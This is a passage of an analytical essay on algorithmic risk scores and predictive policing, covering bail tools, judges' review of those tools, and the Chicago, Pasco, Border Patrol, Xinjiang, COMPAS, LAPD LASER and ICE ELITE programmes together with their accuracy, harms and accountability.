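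If that is right, a much better score would hardly have helped. Suppose that showing the score changes 6% of bail decisions and that, independently, the bail decision changes the outcome for 5% of defendants. Then the score can affect only about 0.3% of outcomes, and researchers would need more than 300,000 defendants in each group to detect that effect. The interim data are incompatible with the large gains in Kleinberg's simulations, at least for this tool used in this way. A modest benefit remains possible, because researchers could not reliably detect a change of less than about six percentage points in those data.

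Imai and colleagues argue that judges need to know whether bail would change a defendant's behavior, but a risk score only estimates what the defendant will do if released. Some high-risk people will reoffend whatever the judge decides, and bail may even make others more likely to reoffend. The researchers propose scores that account for the outcome under each possible decision, but they have not yet built one for courts to use.

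Observational studies have found slightly better results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 of them that found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the randomised evidence deserves more weight.

### Does human review catch the errors?

Giving a judge the last word, a common defence of risk scores, protects defendants only if judges reject bad advice more often than good advice. Judges could fail to do this by accepting whatever the machine recommends, which psychologists call automation bias, or by rejecting the wrong recommendations.

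Judges don't seem to accept risk scores blindly. Those who saw the PSA score disagreed with it in a quarter of cases in Dane County and half of cases in Utah, and Virginia's judges relied on their tool less over time. Algorithmic advice also had modest effects in laboratory studies. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In another, the advice made people more accurate, but they still did considerably worse than the algorithm alone.

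However, frequent overrides are not evidence of careful review. Suppose a tool flags 100 people, of whom 60 would reoffend, and a reviewer cancels 30 flags at random. On average, the reviewer clears 12 people who would not reoffend and 18 who would. That leaves 42 correct flags out of 70, so precision is still 60%. A slightly higher cut-off might have removed as many flags without a reviewer, probably with better results.

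Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in an American city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, about six of the 62 judges, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. It would be unwise to base a policy on so few people, but the difference between the groups is still informative. The better judges were less likely to release people when the case involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker ones tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address did little to predict misconduct.

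In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions, especially for non-white defendants. The judge's veto was valuable, but the judge did about as well without the score, so the veto mostly protected defendants from a problem the tool itself would have introduced. The best rule the researchers found for when to show the score was to show it only for defendants who scored high on nearly everything, and even that lowered the error rate by just one percentage point.

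These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies used different algorithms in different courts, and a weak algorithm is easier to improve on. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an early open language model, and found it harsher than the judge. They gave it only the PSA's inputs, so the test is weak evidence about what a current model could do with a full case file.

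The best evidence for human review comes from outside the courts. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child maltreatment hotline where a software fault sometimes showed staff wrong risk scores. Overall, staff decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced. But staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They presumably noticed that the wrong scores didn't fit what they had learned from the call and the family's records.

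Judges in bail hearings have extra information too, but much of it is noise, and they seldom learn which of their decisions were mistakes. The mistakes they hear about are mostly releases that ended in a crime, so they have good reason to be cautious whatever the score.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct barely changed. These judges may have used the advice as cover for strictness, much as Albright's Kentucky judges used lenient advice as cover for leniency, and neither group had to think the advice was right to follow it.

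An organisation that relies on human review should therefore measure whether its reviewers can tell good flags from bad ones. The rate at which they agree with the system doesn't measure this, because reviewers who approve everything will agree often and reviewers who decide at random will still override many flags. One way to test reviewers is to mix cases with known answers and deliberately wrong scores into their ordinary work. If they reject the wrong scores no more often than the correct ones, their review is not a safeguard.

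## What happened to the people who were flagged?

A defendant with a high risk score gets a hearing, a lawyer and a judge who can disagree with the score, but people on a police list usually get none of these, because many of them face no charge when officers knock on their door or pull them over. Four programmes show what can happen to people who are flagged: a list of likely shooters and shooting victims in Chicago, a sheriff's list of likely offenders in Florida, the US Border Patrol's search for suspicious drivers, and a mass surveillance platform in Xinjiang, western China.

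### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's police based their list on a sound finding, that people whose associates have been murdered are far more likely than others to be murdered themselves. The first version, from March 2013, had only two inputs, the number of homicide victims whom police had arrested with the subject and the number they had arrested with one of the subject's fellow arrestees. The model therefore estimated a person's risk of being killed, not of killing anyone. Headquarters staff adjusted the ranking using their own intelligence and sent 426 names to the city's 22 police districts.

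*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation of this version for RAND, found that commanders had almost no guidance on what to do with the names. In seven districts, officers went looking for people on the list. In ten, they made contact if they happened to notice someone on it, and the other five districts did some of both. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and more than two-thirds didn't mention the list. Only one district had a formal scheme, in which the commander and a local non-profit visited people to tell them they were in danger. It covered fewer than 5% of those listed.

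Over the next year, people on the list were 39% more likely than similar people who were not on it to have some recorded contact with police. They were no less likely to be shot or killed. The city's homicide count was already falling, and the list did not make it fall faster. Even preventing every murder of someone on the list would have reduced the total by less than 1%, because only three of the 405 people murdered in Chicago that year were among the 426 people on it.

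The only significant difference in gun violence outcomes was that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate rests on nine people from the list and five from the matched group, and its standard error implies a 95% range of about 1.2 to 6.7. The list may have provoked some shootings, or police may have consulted it for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues favour the second explanation, which came from the police, and they found no sign of a surge in violence by people on the list. If they are right, the programme may have helped to solve some shootings, although its model was designed to find likely victims.

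Later predictions were much more accurate. The list's developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate model trained on Chicago police records of almost 644,000 people. Of the 500 people the model rated most at risk, almost 13% were shot within 18 months.

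A correct prediction is of little use to the person flagged unless it leads to effective help. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot* describes Shaquon Thomas, a 19-year-old rapper with a score above 500, near the top of the scale. He had already survived one shooting before he was shot dead in May 2015.

By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The model's inputs now included age, arrests, gang affiliation and past incidents as a victim of violence. Everyone arrested in the four years before the calculation got a score, even if the arrest was for a non-violent misdemeanour. People who had been shot but never arrested got no score, even though the programme was meant to find people in danger.

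The inspector general judged the scores unreliable, mainly because the police did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019. An arrest also counted the same whether or not it led to a conviction. The people using the scores did not always understand them. One commander believed that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but police had confirmed only 16% as gang members.

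### Robert McDaniel

In mid-2013, a group that included two police officers and a social worker visited Robert McDaniel at his home in Chicago, according to The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021). McDaniel had been arrested for marijuana and street gambling, but never for violence. The visitors told him that he was more likely than 99.9% of Chicagoans to be shot or to have a shooting connected to him. They offered help finding a job or mental health care, and warned that police would be watching him. According to Knight Science Journalism, a police commander who knew that McDaniel's best friend had been killed told McDaniel the same could happen to him. The friend's death may explain McDaniel's score, if police had once arrested the two together.

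According to McDaniel, officers then started hanging around the shop where he worked. They had the shop's safe opened, found a small amount of marijuana and charged him with possession. Neighbours had seen police come to his house and leave without him, and some concluded he was an informant. McDaniel says this suspicion is why someone shot him in the knee and two gunmen shot him again in August 2020.

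The 2013 visit is well documented, and a surveillance camera recorded the 2020 shooting. The Verge could not confirm the first shooting from police records, and the motive for both shootings comes from McDaniel's account. His explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from one case how often the list put people in danger, and RAND found no increase in shootings of people on it. Anyone who checked the list later might count the prediction about McDaniel as correct, although the second shooting came seven years after the visit. If he is right about the motive, the prediction came true partly because police acted on it.

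### Pasco County

Deputies in Pasco County, Florida, had much clearer instructions than Chicago's commanders. *Targeted*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), describes how the sheriff's office chose its "prolific offenders". Software gave people points for being a suspect and for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges. It raised the scores of people who missed court dates, broke probation or appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months, analysts reviewed the highest scorers by hand and picked about 100.

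Almost 1,000 people were on the list in its first five years, from 2015 to 2020, and at least one in ten of them were under 18. Deputies made more than 12,500 checks on them and on other targets, often at their homes. One target, 15-year-old Rio Wojtecki, had been arrested for stealing motorised bicycles and already had a probation officer. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about four months, although they acknowledged more than once that he was staying out of trouble.

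When people would not cooperate, deputies looked for other violations, such as long grass or missing house numbers. A former corporal, Royce Rodgers, said his captain wanted the visits to be aggressive enough to make people move away. Rodgers was suing the sheriff's office at the time, but its own documents support his account. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account by the lawyers who sued the sheriff, quotes a deputy who wrote in an email that the goal was "to get them to move away or go to prison".

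The visits also affected relatives. Tammy Heilman's 16-year-old son was on the list. When a deputy asked her about the boy's dirt bike, she drove away. The deputy followed her, and deputies arrested her on charges that included resisting an officer. Two years later, they arrested her again after she pushed a screen door into a deputy's chest. She says this was an accident. She spent 76 days in jail, accepted a plea deal and has a felony conviction, which she says has kept her from finding work.

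Not every family objected to the deputies' visits. McGrory and Bedi interviewed 21 families. Two parents said they were having trouble with their children and were glad that deputies had stepped in, and a third was surprised but not bothered. The rest found the visits unhelpful or unbearable.

Burglaries and thefts fell in Pasco after the sheriff introduced his wider intelligence programme in 2011, and his office credited the programme. But property crime fell by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, while violent crime rose only in Pasco. In the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation*, the office argued that the regional decline supported its approach because neighbouring forces shared it. One of those forces identified prolific offenders and sometimes checked on them, but four others said they used no algorithm to choose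 priority offenders. Nobody compared listed people with similar unlisted people, as RAND had done in Chicago, so the effect of the visits on crime remains unknown.

Four residents sued the sheriff in 2021. One was on the list and three were parents of listed children, according to the Institute for Justice (2025), which represented them. The sheriff settled in December 2024, just before the trial. He admitted that checks at the plaintiffs' homes had violated their constitutional rights and promised never to restart the programme. FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program* reports a payment of $105,000. The sheriff's office told WFLA that settling was "strictly a financial decision" and that a court had found its written policies constitutional.

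### The Border Patrol's suspicious drivers

Nobody outside the Border Patrol knows how many vehicles its programme has flagged. Its software looks for patterns such as quick trips to the border region and detours that seem designed to avoid checkpoints. The local police who then stop a flagged car often don't tell the driver the real reason.

Tau and Burke used court records, testimony and messages between officers to document individual stops. In 2022, Alek Schott drove from Houston to a town near the Mexican border, stayed overnight, went to a business meeting with a colleague and drove home. At the Border Patrol's request, sheriff's deputies stopped him, held him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing.

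Three years later, police in Texas stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, who was driving parcels from South Carolina to Mexico. They found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the cash and the truck, but the employer estimates he spent $20,000 on lawyers.

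These cases show that a flag can lead to a long search or an arrest of someone who is never charged, but they can't show how often that happens. Insiders' accounts differ, and none of them is a measurement of the programme's precision. A former agent in California said he found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector knew of no seizures based solely on travel patterns. The deputy who stopped Schott remarked after the search that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". All three could be accurately describing their own experience, since a skilled agent who picks only the most promising cases will find contraband more often than a deputy who acts on every tip.

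The Border Patrol's use of financial records is newer and less well documented. 404 Media's September 2026 report on it grew out of a traffic stop in Montana. *The Highway Tip Sheet* (Uncovered Investigates, 2026) reports that a state trooper pulled over Kyle Olson for an obstructed licence plate, but records show that a federal intelligence referral preceded the stop. Olson was charged with drunk driving and later with distributing marijuana (Davis, 2026). The flag may therefore have been right about him, but the charges alone don't establish that he was guilty.

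It is unclear whether the financial data include ordinary bank statements. *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units* (Techdirt, 2026) refers to bank records, while *Federal Agents Are Secretly Monitoring Americans' Financial Transactions* (Landymore, 2026) refers to transactions. Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, has declined to explain which data it uses or whether it gets warrants. That refusal doesn't show that agents can see everyone's bank account, though it offers little reassurance that they can't.

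### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Xinjiang's police flagged and detained people on a far larger scale. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined data on the movements of phones, vehicles and identity cards with data on electricity use, fuel purchases and information officials gathered on home visits. For *China's Algorithms of Repression*, Human Rights Watch (2019) examined a copy of the mobile app officials used to enter data and receive instructions. The app had fields for a person's blood type and exact height, and it rated officials on how well they completed their tasks.

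Many of the acts the platform treated as suspicious were legal, such as using too much electricity, rarely using the front door, not socialising with neighbours, and collecting money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs for getting around censorship. Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform's logic consisted of simple rules. For example, if the person driving a car was not its registered owner, the platform could send an official to investigate.

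The *China Cables*, leaked Chinese government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, include a police bulletin about one week in June 2017. That week, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to guarded camps that people could not freely leave, which the government called education and training centres. They arrested another 706 on criminal grounds.

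Human Rights Watch later analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in the region. It concluded that the vast majority of the people flagged had done nothing illegal or violent. One woman was detained for "links to sensitive countries" after the platform recorded four calls from a foreign number, and researchers who rang that number reached her sister.

The bulletin and the list are direct evidence that flags led to detention. We have to partly infer how much the software mattered to any one decision, because officials investigated people after the platform flagged them and also detained some people for other reasons. China describes the camps as vocational training to prevent extremism, and credits its security campaign with ending a series of deadly attacks. Real attacks did occur before 2017, but their absence afterwards can't show that the flags were accurate.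 A government that locks up a large enough share of a population will probably catch some of the people who would have been violent, even if it chooses at random.

The political differences between Xinjiang and the three American programmes matter more than the differences in software. The Chinese government had decided to detain Uyghurs and other Muslims on a mass scale and to suppress much of their religious practice. Detainees could not challenge the flag in an independent court, and local journalists could not investigate it. In the United States, Schott could sue a sheriff's office, and Pasco's residents won a settlement. We can therefore infer little from Xinjiang about where an American police list will lead by itself, but it is good evidence that very simple predictions are enough to organise mass detention if nothing restrains the government that uses them.

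### Did the flag lead to help or to enforcement?

| Programme | Inputs | Number flagged | Usual response | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, first version | Arrests alongside people later murdered | 426 | Contact with police | No fewer shootings or killings, more arrests for shootings |
| Pasco County | Arrests, suspicion, mentions in police reports | Almost 1,000 in five years | Repeated visits, citations | Property crime fell about as much as nearby |
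| Border Patrol | Routes and some financial data | Unknown | Traffic stop, often a search | None published |
| Xinjiang | Movements, phones, electricity use, religious practice | 24,412 in one week | Detention in a camp | No reliable measure of violence prevented |

All four programmes relied mainly on enforcement, and only the two local American ones offered any help. In Pasco, this was mostly a small card with the contact details of 20 health providers, charities and government agencies. Chicago offered more serious help, but its scores could also be used to help decide whom prosecutors should pursue more aggressively. Someone who received a warning visit could face harsher charges if later arrested, even if he had never been convicted of anything.

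This imbalance is not surprising, since the police ran the lists and arrest is what police are equipped to do. Arrests are also easier to count. Former Pasco supervisors said that managers asked at the end of every shift how many checks each squad had made, but nobody seems to have asked how many teenagers had found jobs.

Combining help with a threat can also lead people to refuse the help. Years after the visit to McDaniel, The Verge brought him together with Charles Perry, who had been one of the visitors. Perry was a former prisoner who now helped people leave violent lives, and he again offered to help McDaniel find work or training. McDaniel refused because he saw the offer as part of the system that had put him in danger.

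Focused deterrence tries to combine enforcement and help more carefully. Police, prosecutors, social workers and respected local people meet members of a violent group, warn them that another shooting will bring concentrated enforcement against the whole group, and offer help to anyone who wants to leave. Saunders and colleagues cite a 2012 review that found the approach promising for reducing violence. Pasco's policies referred to the work of David Kennedy, the criminologist who did most to develop the approach, but Kennedy called the office's treatment of teenagers "child abuse".

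The success of focused deterrence is only indirect evidence for predictive lists. Police and community members chose the people without an algorithm, and nearly all the studies measured crime across a neighbourhood or city instead of following the people who were warned. The studies also can't show whether the threat, the help or the combination reduced crime.

A randomised trial in Chicago offered help without the threat. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,456 men at high risk, some chosen by an algorithm and others referred by outreach workers or on release from custody. The programme offered the treatment group an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy, and 55% started. After 20 months, the trial's main measure of serious violence showed no significant change. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65%, but after adjusting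 for the number of outcomes tested, the researchers could not rule out chance.

The results were much better for men whom outreach workers had referred. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and the number of times they were shot or killed fell by 43%. The benefit was concentrated among the referred men whom the algorithm also rated as high-risk. The researchers had planned in advance to examine this subgroup, but the finding still needs replication because it comes from only one subgroup. It suggests that an algorithm can find men in danger, and that outreach workers who know them can tell which are ready to accept help.

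Support can be worthwhile even when most flags are false alarms, as with the counsellor's telephone call in the earlier example. Of the 500 people whom Heller and colleagues' model rated most at risk, about 65 were shot. A programme that helped all 500 and prevented a fifth of those shootings would spare 13 people, or one for every 38 it helped. The 435 people who were not shot would also have received a job or therapy, which they might well have wanted anyway.

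### How lists and purposes grew

All three American programmes expanded after they began. Chicago's grew from a list of 426 names to 399,412 scores in about five years. This exaggerates the growth in data, because the first model had already scored many people who never reached the list. But in 2013 commanders received only a few hundred names, whereas by 2018 any sworn officer could look up hundreds of thousands of people on a dashboard.

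Officials also began using the scores for more purposes. In March 2015, Chicago police officers began mentioning them in arrest reports, which outside agencies could read. The county sheriff received the scores under a data-sharing agreement, and prosecutors sometimes got them with a defendant's records. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois told state senators in 2018 that immigration officials also used the list when considering applications for legal status.

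Pasco's sheriff first focused on property crime, then in 2019 announced plans to monitor people who had repeatedly been committed to psychiatric hospitals. His office also had access to pupils' grades, attendance and child welfare records. Another part of the Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* found that the office's manual described children as potential offenders on the basis of such records.

The Border Patrol's licence plate reader programme began as a way to catch smugglers near the border. According to a 2017 policy document, the agency might install hidden cameras for a set period and remove them once an investigation ended. Some have since become permanent, and there are now readers around Detroit and more than 120 miles from the border in Arizona. The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026) reports new readers in Southern California that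 also appear to belong to the Border Patrol. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) notes that the programme has run under administrations of both parties, so its growth can't be attributed to one president.

Such growth happens because, once a department has a database and a formula, scoring another 100,000 people costs almost nothing, and each new use looks like a better return on money already spent. Some of the uses are also reasonable on their own. If the list did help Chicago's detectives solve shootings, victims' families had reason to be glad of it.

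A score that is good enough for one purpose may not be good enough for another. Suppose that 13% of the people above some cut-off will be shot. That is a strong reason to offer all of them a job, but no reason to charge any of them more severely after an arrest, because the score estimates their chance of being a victim. Each new purpose therefore needs its own test of accuracy and its own cut-off. Chicago's police never evaluated the second through fifth versions of their model for any purpose.

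Police were also slow to take people off the lists. Dalanea Taylor had been out of prison for nine months without another arrest when Pasco deputies said they would keep monitoring her for a "couple of years". Chicago kept scores for people who had gone more than four years without an arrest. A simple rule that scores expire unless someone justifies renewing them would have dealt with both cases.

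A programme's scores could remain in use after it ended. After Chicago shut down its models in November 2019, the inspector general advised the police to delete the scores from their databases, tell commanders that the programme was over, and make sure outside agencies could no longer see the results.

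## Who could inspect these systems, and who answered for failures?

Chicago's inspector general had the authority to examine police records, which is how the office discovered that the city's risk scores were out of date. The people who were scored had no such authority, and neither did their lawyers. Someone has to find a fault before anyone can answer for it, so it matters who can inspect these systems and how much they can see.

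### Four kinds of secrecy

Outsiders may be unable to check a system because its formula is a trade secret, nobody can interpret the model, the public doesn't know the programme exists, or the person flagged never finds out. These problems need different remedies, though people tend to call all such systems "black boxes".

COMPAS is the standard example of a trade secret. Its maker knows how the formula works and could publish it. The formula is probably close to a simple weighted sum, so most statisticians could understand it if it were published.

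Publishing a large language model would help much less, because its billions of learned numbers don't show why it gave a particular answer. ELITE, a tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to find people to deport, includes generative AI that extracts information from records such as warrants, according to FedScoop. An officer may never learn why the model picked an address, but he can open the warrant and check whether it's correct. He can't check a prediction about next year against an existing record, so an uninterpretable model is a bigger problem when it's used for prediction.

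The public did not know about the Border Patrol's programme for flagging drivers until 2025, and so could not ask for its false positive rate before then.

The Los Angeles police had publicly described Operation LASER, but many people on its list didn't know they were on it. Publishing the formula would not have helped them, because a man who doesn't know he has been flagged can't point out that prosecutors dropped the charge behind the flag.

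### What Eric Loomis asked to see

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a chart of COMPAS risk scores, which rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to lock someone up, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

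Loomis wanted to know how COMPAS weighed the facts about him and turned them into scores. His lawyer argued that the secrecy prevented a defendant from challenging the tool's scientific validity (Rosenberg, 2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument and upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could correct any mistakes and argue that other facts made the scores wrong, because he had the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, such as his 12 past arrests.

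That protects defendants against clerical errors, but it doesn't let them challenge the formula. Suppose half of a defendant's score came from arrests when he was a teenager. He could confirm that the arrests happened, but he couldn't object that they counted for too much, because he wouldn't know how much they counted. The judge wouldn't know either. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that a court couldn't tell whether COMPAS was comparing a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

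The justices did limit how judges could use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any background report that includes COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the maker has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors;
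- the scores compare defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study of their accuracy in Wisconsin;
- some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score but no guidance on how far to discount it. The limits are also hard to enforce. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices accepted that other factors supported his decision. Any judge can say the same, and may sincerely believe it, even if the score influenced the sentence. The company, by then called equivant, announced the ruling under the heading *Wisconsin vs. Loomis: Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing*, though it quoted the court's condition that judges use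 the tool properly.

Trade secrecy was a bigger obstacle for Loomis than for researchers. ProPublica tested COMPAS in Florida without the formula by comparing scores with later criminal records. California's prison system did a similar study in 2010 and found that the general reoffending scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012 and still had no such study four years later. The company's secrecy can't explain that delay, because the state had the scores and the criminal records.

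### Parallel construction

Parallel construction is the practice of giving a separate, lawful reason for a stop or search in order to conceal what really prompted it. With prediction software, it usually works like this:

1. The software flags a car, and an agent passes the tip to a local officer.
2. The officer follows the car until the driver breaks a minor traffic rule.
3. The officer stops the car for that violation and looks for a reason to search it.
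4. The police report mentions the violation but not the software.

If the driver ends up in court, his lawyer can dispute whether he failed to signal, but she can't question the software's accuracy because nothing in the file suggests that software was used.

Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, notes that the real reason for such stops came out only through drivers' inquiries and court proceedings. In one almost accidental exception in September 2025, an officer told a woman on a multistate road trip that her driving pattern had been flagged as suspicious. Police have hidden their use of facial recognition in a similar way. A Chicago police training presentation advised officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence."

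The practice also hides the evidence needed to evaluate the software. Suppose officers stop 100 flagged cars and find drugs in five. The court files would show five drug cases that apparently began with a broken tail light, and the other 95 drivers would go home with a warning or a ticket. Nobody could tell from these records that the software's precision was 5%, and the agency running it might not know either unless officers reported back.

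Police have long protected informants by building a case on other evidence, and they can reasonably argue that a software tip deserves the same treatment. But a judge can question the police in private about a source only if the judge knows it exists, and parallel construction conceals its existence.

### What the Los Angeles inspector general found

Operation LASER began in one part of Los Angeles in September 2011 and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 police areas by 2018. Analysts read arrest reports and officers' notes, then gave each person they picked out:

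- 5 points for belonging to a gang
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for any past arrest with a handgun
- 5 points for any violent crime on their record
- 1 point for each "quality police contact" in the past two years

Each area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points as "chronic offenders". In 2017 the department changed two of the rules to give a person 5 points for every violent crime arrest and every gun incident in the past two years. Someone with four such arrests now got 20 points instead of 5.

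The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that many areas didn't follow these rules. The department's written guidance did not define a violent crime, a gang member or a "quality" contact, and gave no instructions about arrests that prosecutors had rejected. Of the eight areas the inspector general's staff visited, five took informal suggestions from officers, two ignored the points, and three listed people who had been arrested only for property crimes. Of the 637 people in the programme's database, 112 had zero points.

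The areas differed just as much in how they treated the people they listed. Four of the eight sent people a letter telling them they were on the list. Two areas did nothing further about the people they listed, while another told patrol officers to try to contact them every day. The city's lawyers had approved a notice for officers stating that being on the list was not grounds for detaining anyone. But one area's version of the notice told officers to stop the person, and a later version told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

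The review also found less harm than the programme's critics might have expected. Nearly 30% of the people in the database had no recorded activity, and when officers tried to find someone, they failed about 70% of the time. The inspector general could connect only one complaint and one use of force to the list. But the low number of complaints is weak evidence of little harm, because people can't complain about a list they don't know they are on. The ethnic make-up of the list roughly matched that of people arrested for violent crime, which suggests that the selection added little bias beyond any already in the arrests, but doesn't show whether the arrests were fair.

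The patrol records were no better. Police cars spent 138,498 hours in LASER's target zones in 2018, but they were parked and empty for 51% of that time. Three zones contained police buildings, whose car parks accounted for up to a third of the total. The department's two tracking systems gave very different figures for PredPol. In one area they recorded 3,877 and 901 hours for the same year, and in another 9 and 373. About three-quarters of the visits to PredPol squares in January 2019 lasted less than a minute. The title of MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* is a fair summary.

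An earlier, more favourable evaluation of LASER came from Justice & Security Strategies, a research firm that had helped the police design the programme and received $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 in grant money spent on it. In 2018 the firm credited LASER with a 56% fall in homicides in the first area to use it, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The firm had compared that area with 18 others, so its work deserves some weight. But the figures were six years old, and the inspector general knew of no study of the areas that adopted LASER later.

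The department suspended the chronic offender list in August 2018, as the review was starting. It first proposed to reform the list by dropping gang membership and police contacts from the criteria, abolishing the quota of 12, and letting people find out whether they were listed and appeal. In April 2019, Police Chief Michel Moore decided to scrap it instead, Police Magazine (2019) reported. The department also promised to rework its strategies for high-crime places, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. It kept PredPol for another year.

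### Who answered for ELITE?

ELITE, which Palantir built for ICE, displays potential deportation targets on a map. An officer can open a file on each person and see a score for how likely they are to live at the address shown. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed the tool in January 2026, drawing on internal documents and an ICE officer's testimony in an Oregon court the month before.

The officer had taken part in a raid in Woodburn that began with a lead from ELITE, an app he compared to Google Maps. "The app could say 100 percent, and it's wrong," he testified, as quoted by the Office of Rep. Goldman (2026). When the court asked where its data came from, he could only say "all kinds of sources". Laperruque reports that the officer did not know what evidence the app's recommendations rested on. He therefore knew that the leads could be wrong but could find out which ones only by going to the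 locations.

The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, found that the leads could also be wrong about who was deportable. The map showed people with an "immigration nexus", which, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, could mean little more than past contact with immigration authorities and could include people who had since become citizens. In Woodburn, officers followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. They later cited suspicions of smuggling or trafficking, which Kasubhai called unfounded and pretextual.

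It is hard to say who should answer for a bad lead:

- Palantir built the tool, but ICE decides whom to look for and what to do with the results.
- ICE gave the tool to its officers, but its parent department, DHS, maintains that the results are not a principal basis for decisions.
- The officer acted on the lead, but he hadn't chosen the data and couldn't inspect it.

DHS's position matters because US agencies must classify an AI system as "high-impact", which brings stricter safeguards, if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) quotes the definition. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports that DHS presumed ELITE was high-impact but then decided it wasn't, as it did for 49 of its 238 AI systems.

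This decision makes some sense if we consider only the AI component. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* describes a tool that deciphers hard-to-read addresses in old records, which doesn't involve deciding whom to arrest. But ELITE's user guide, quoted by the ACLU, describes a system for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets", and the Woodburn officer testified that the raid was based on a lead from ELITE. An assessment of only the address-reading component would miss most of what can go wrong.

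Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, uses the term "handoff problem" for harm that arises between the technology and the officer. She told the National Academies workshop that this can happen even if the technology has no fault, because nobody has settled what the officer should do with its output. She gave the example of an officer who keeps returning to a neighbourhood because he remembers several past predictions about it, although the software has made no new one.

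Data can also pass between an agency and a vendor without anyone clearly taking charge of it. WNYC's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* describes a separate dispute over health insurance records. When the plaintiffs asked how officials had made sure that contractors erased the data, they were told that ICE had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer there. ICE staff apparently asked Palantir to delete the file, but deleting it from a chat does not erase copies that people have already saved.

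Kasubhai held the agency responsible for the arrests. In February 2026 he barred ICE from making immigration arrests without a warrant in Oregon unless the officer first had good reason to think that particular person would escape before the officer could get one. ICE must also report on warrantless arrests every 30 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The government argued that a January memo to officers had already fixed the problem, and it has appealed. The order doesn't require anyone to test or correct ELITE. In April, members of Congress asked DHS whether it had ever assessed the tool.

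### Who found the failures?

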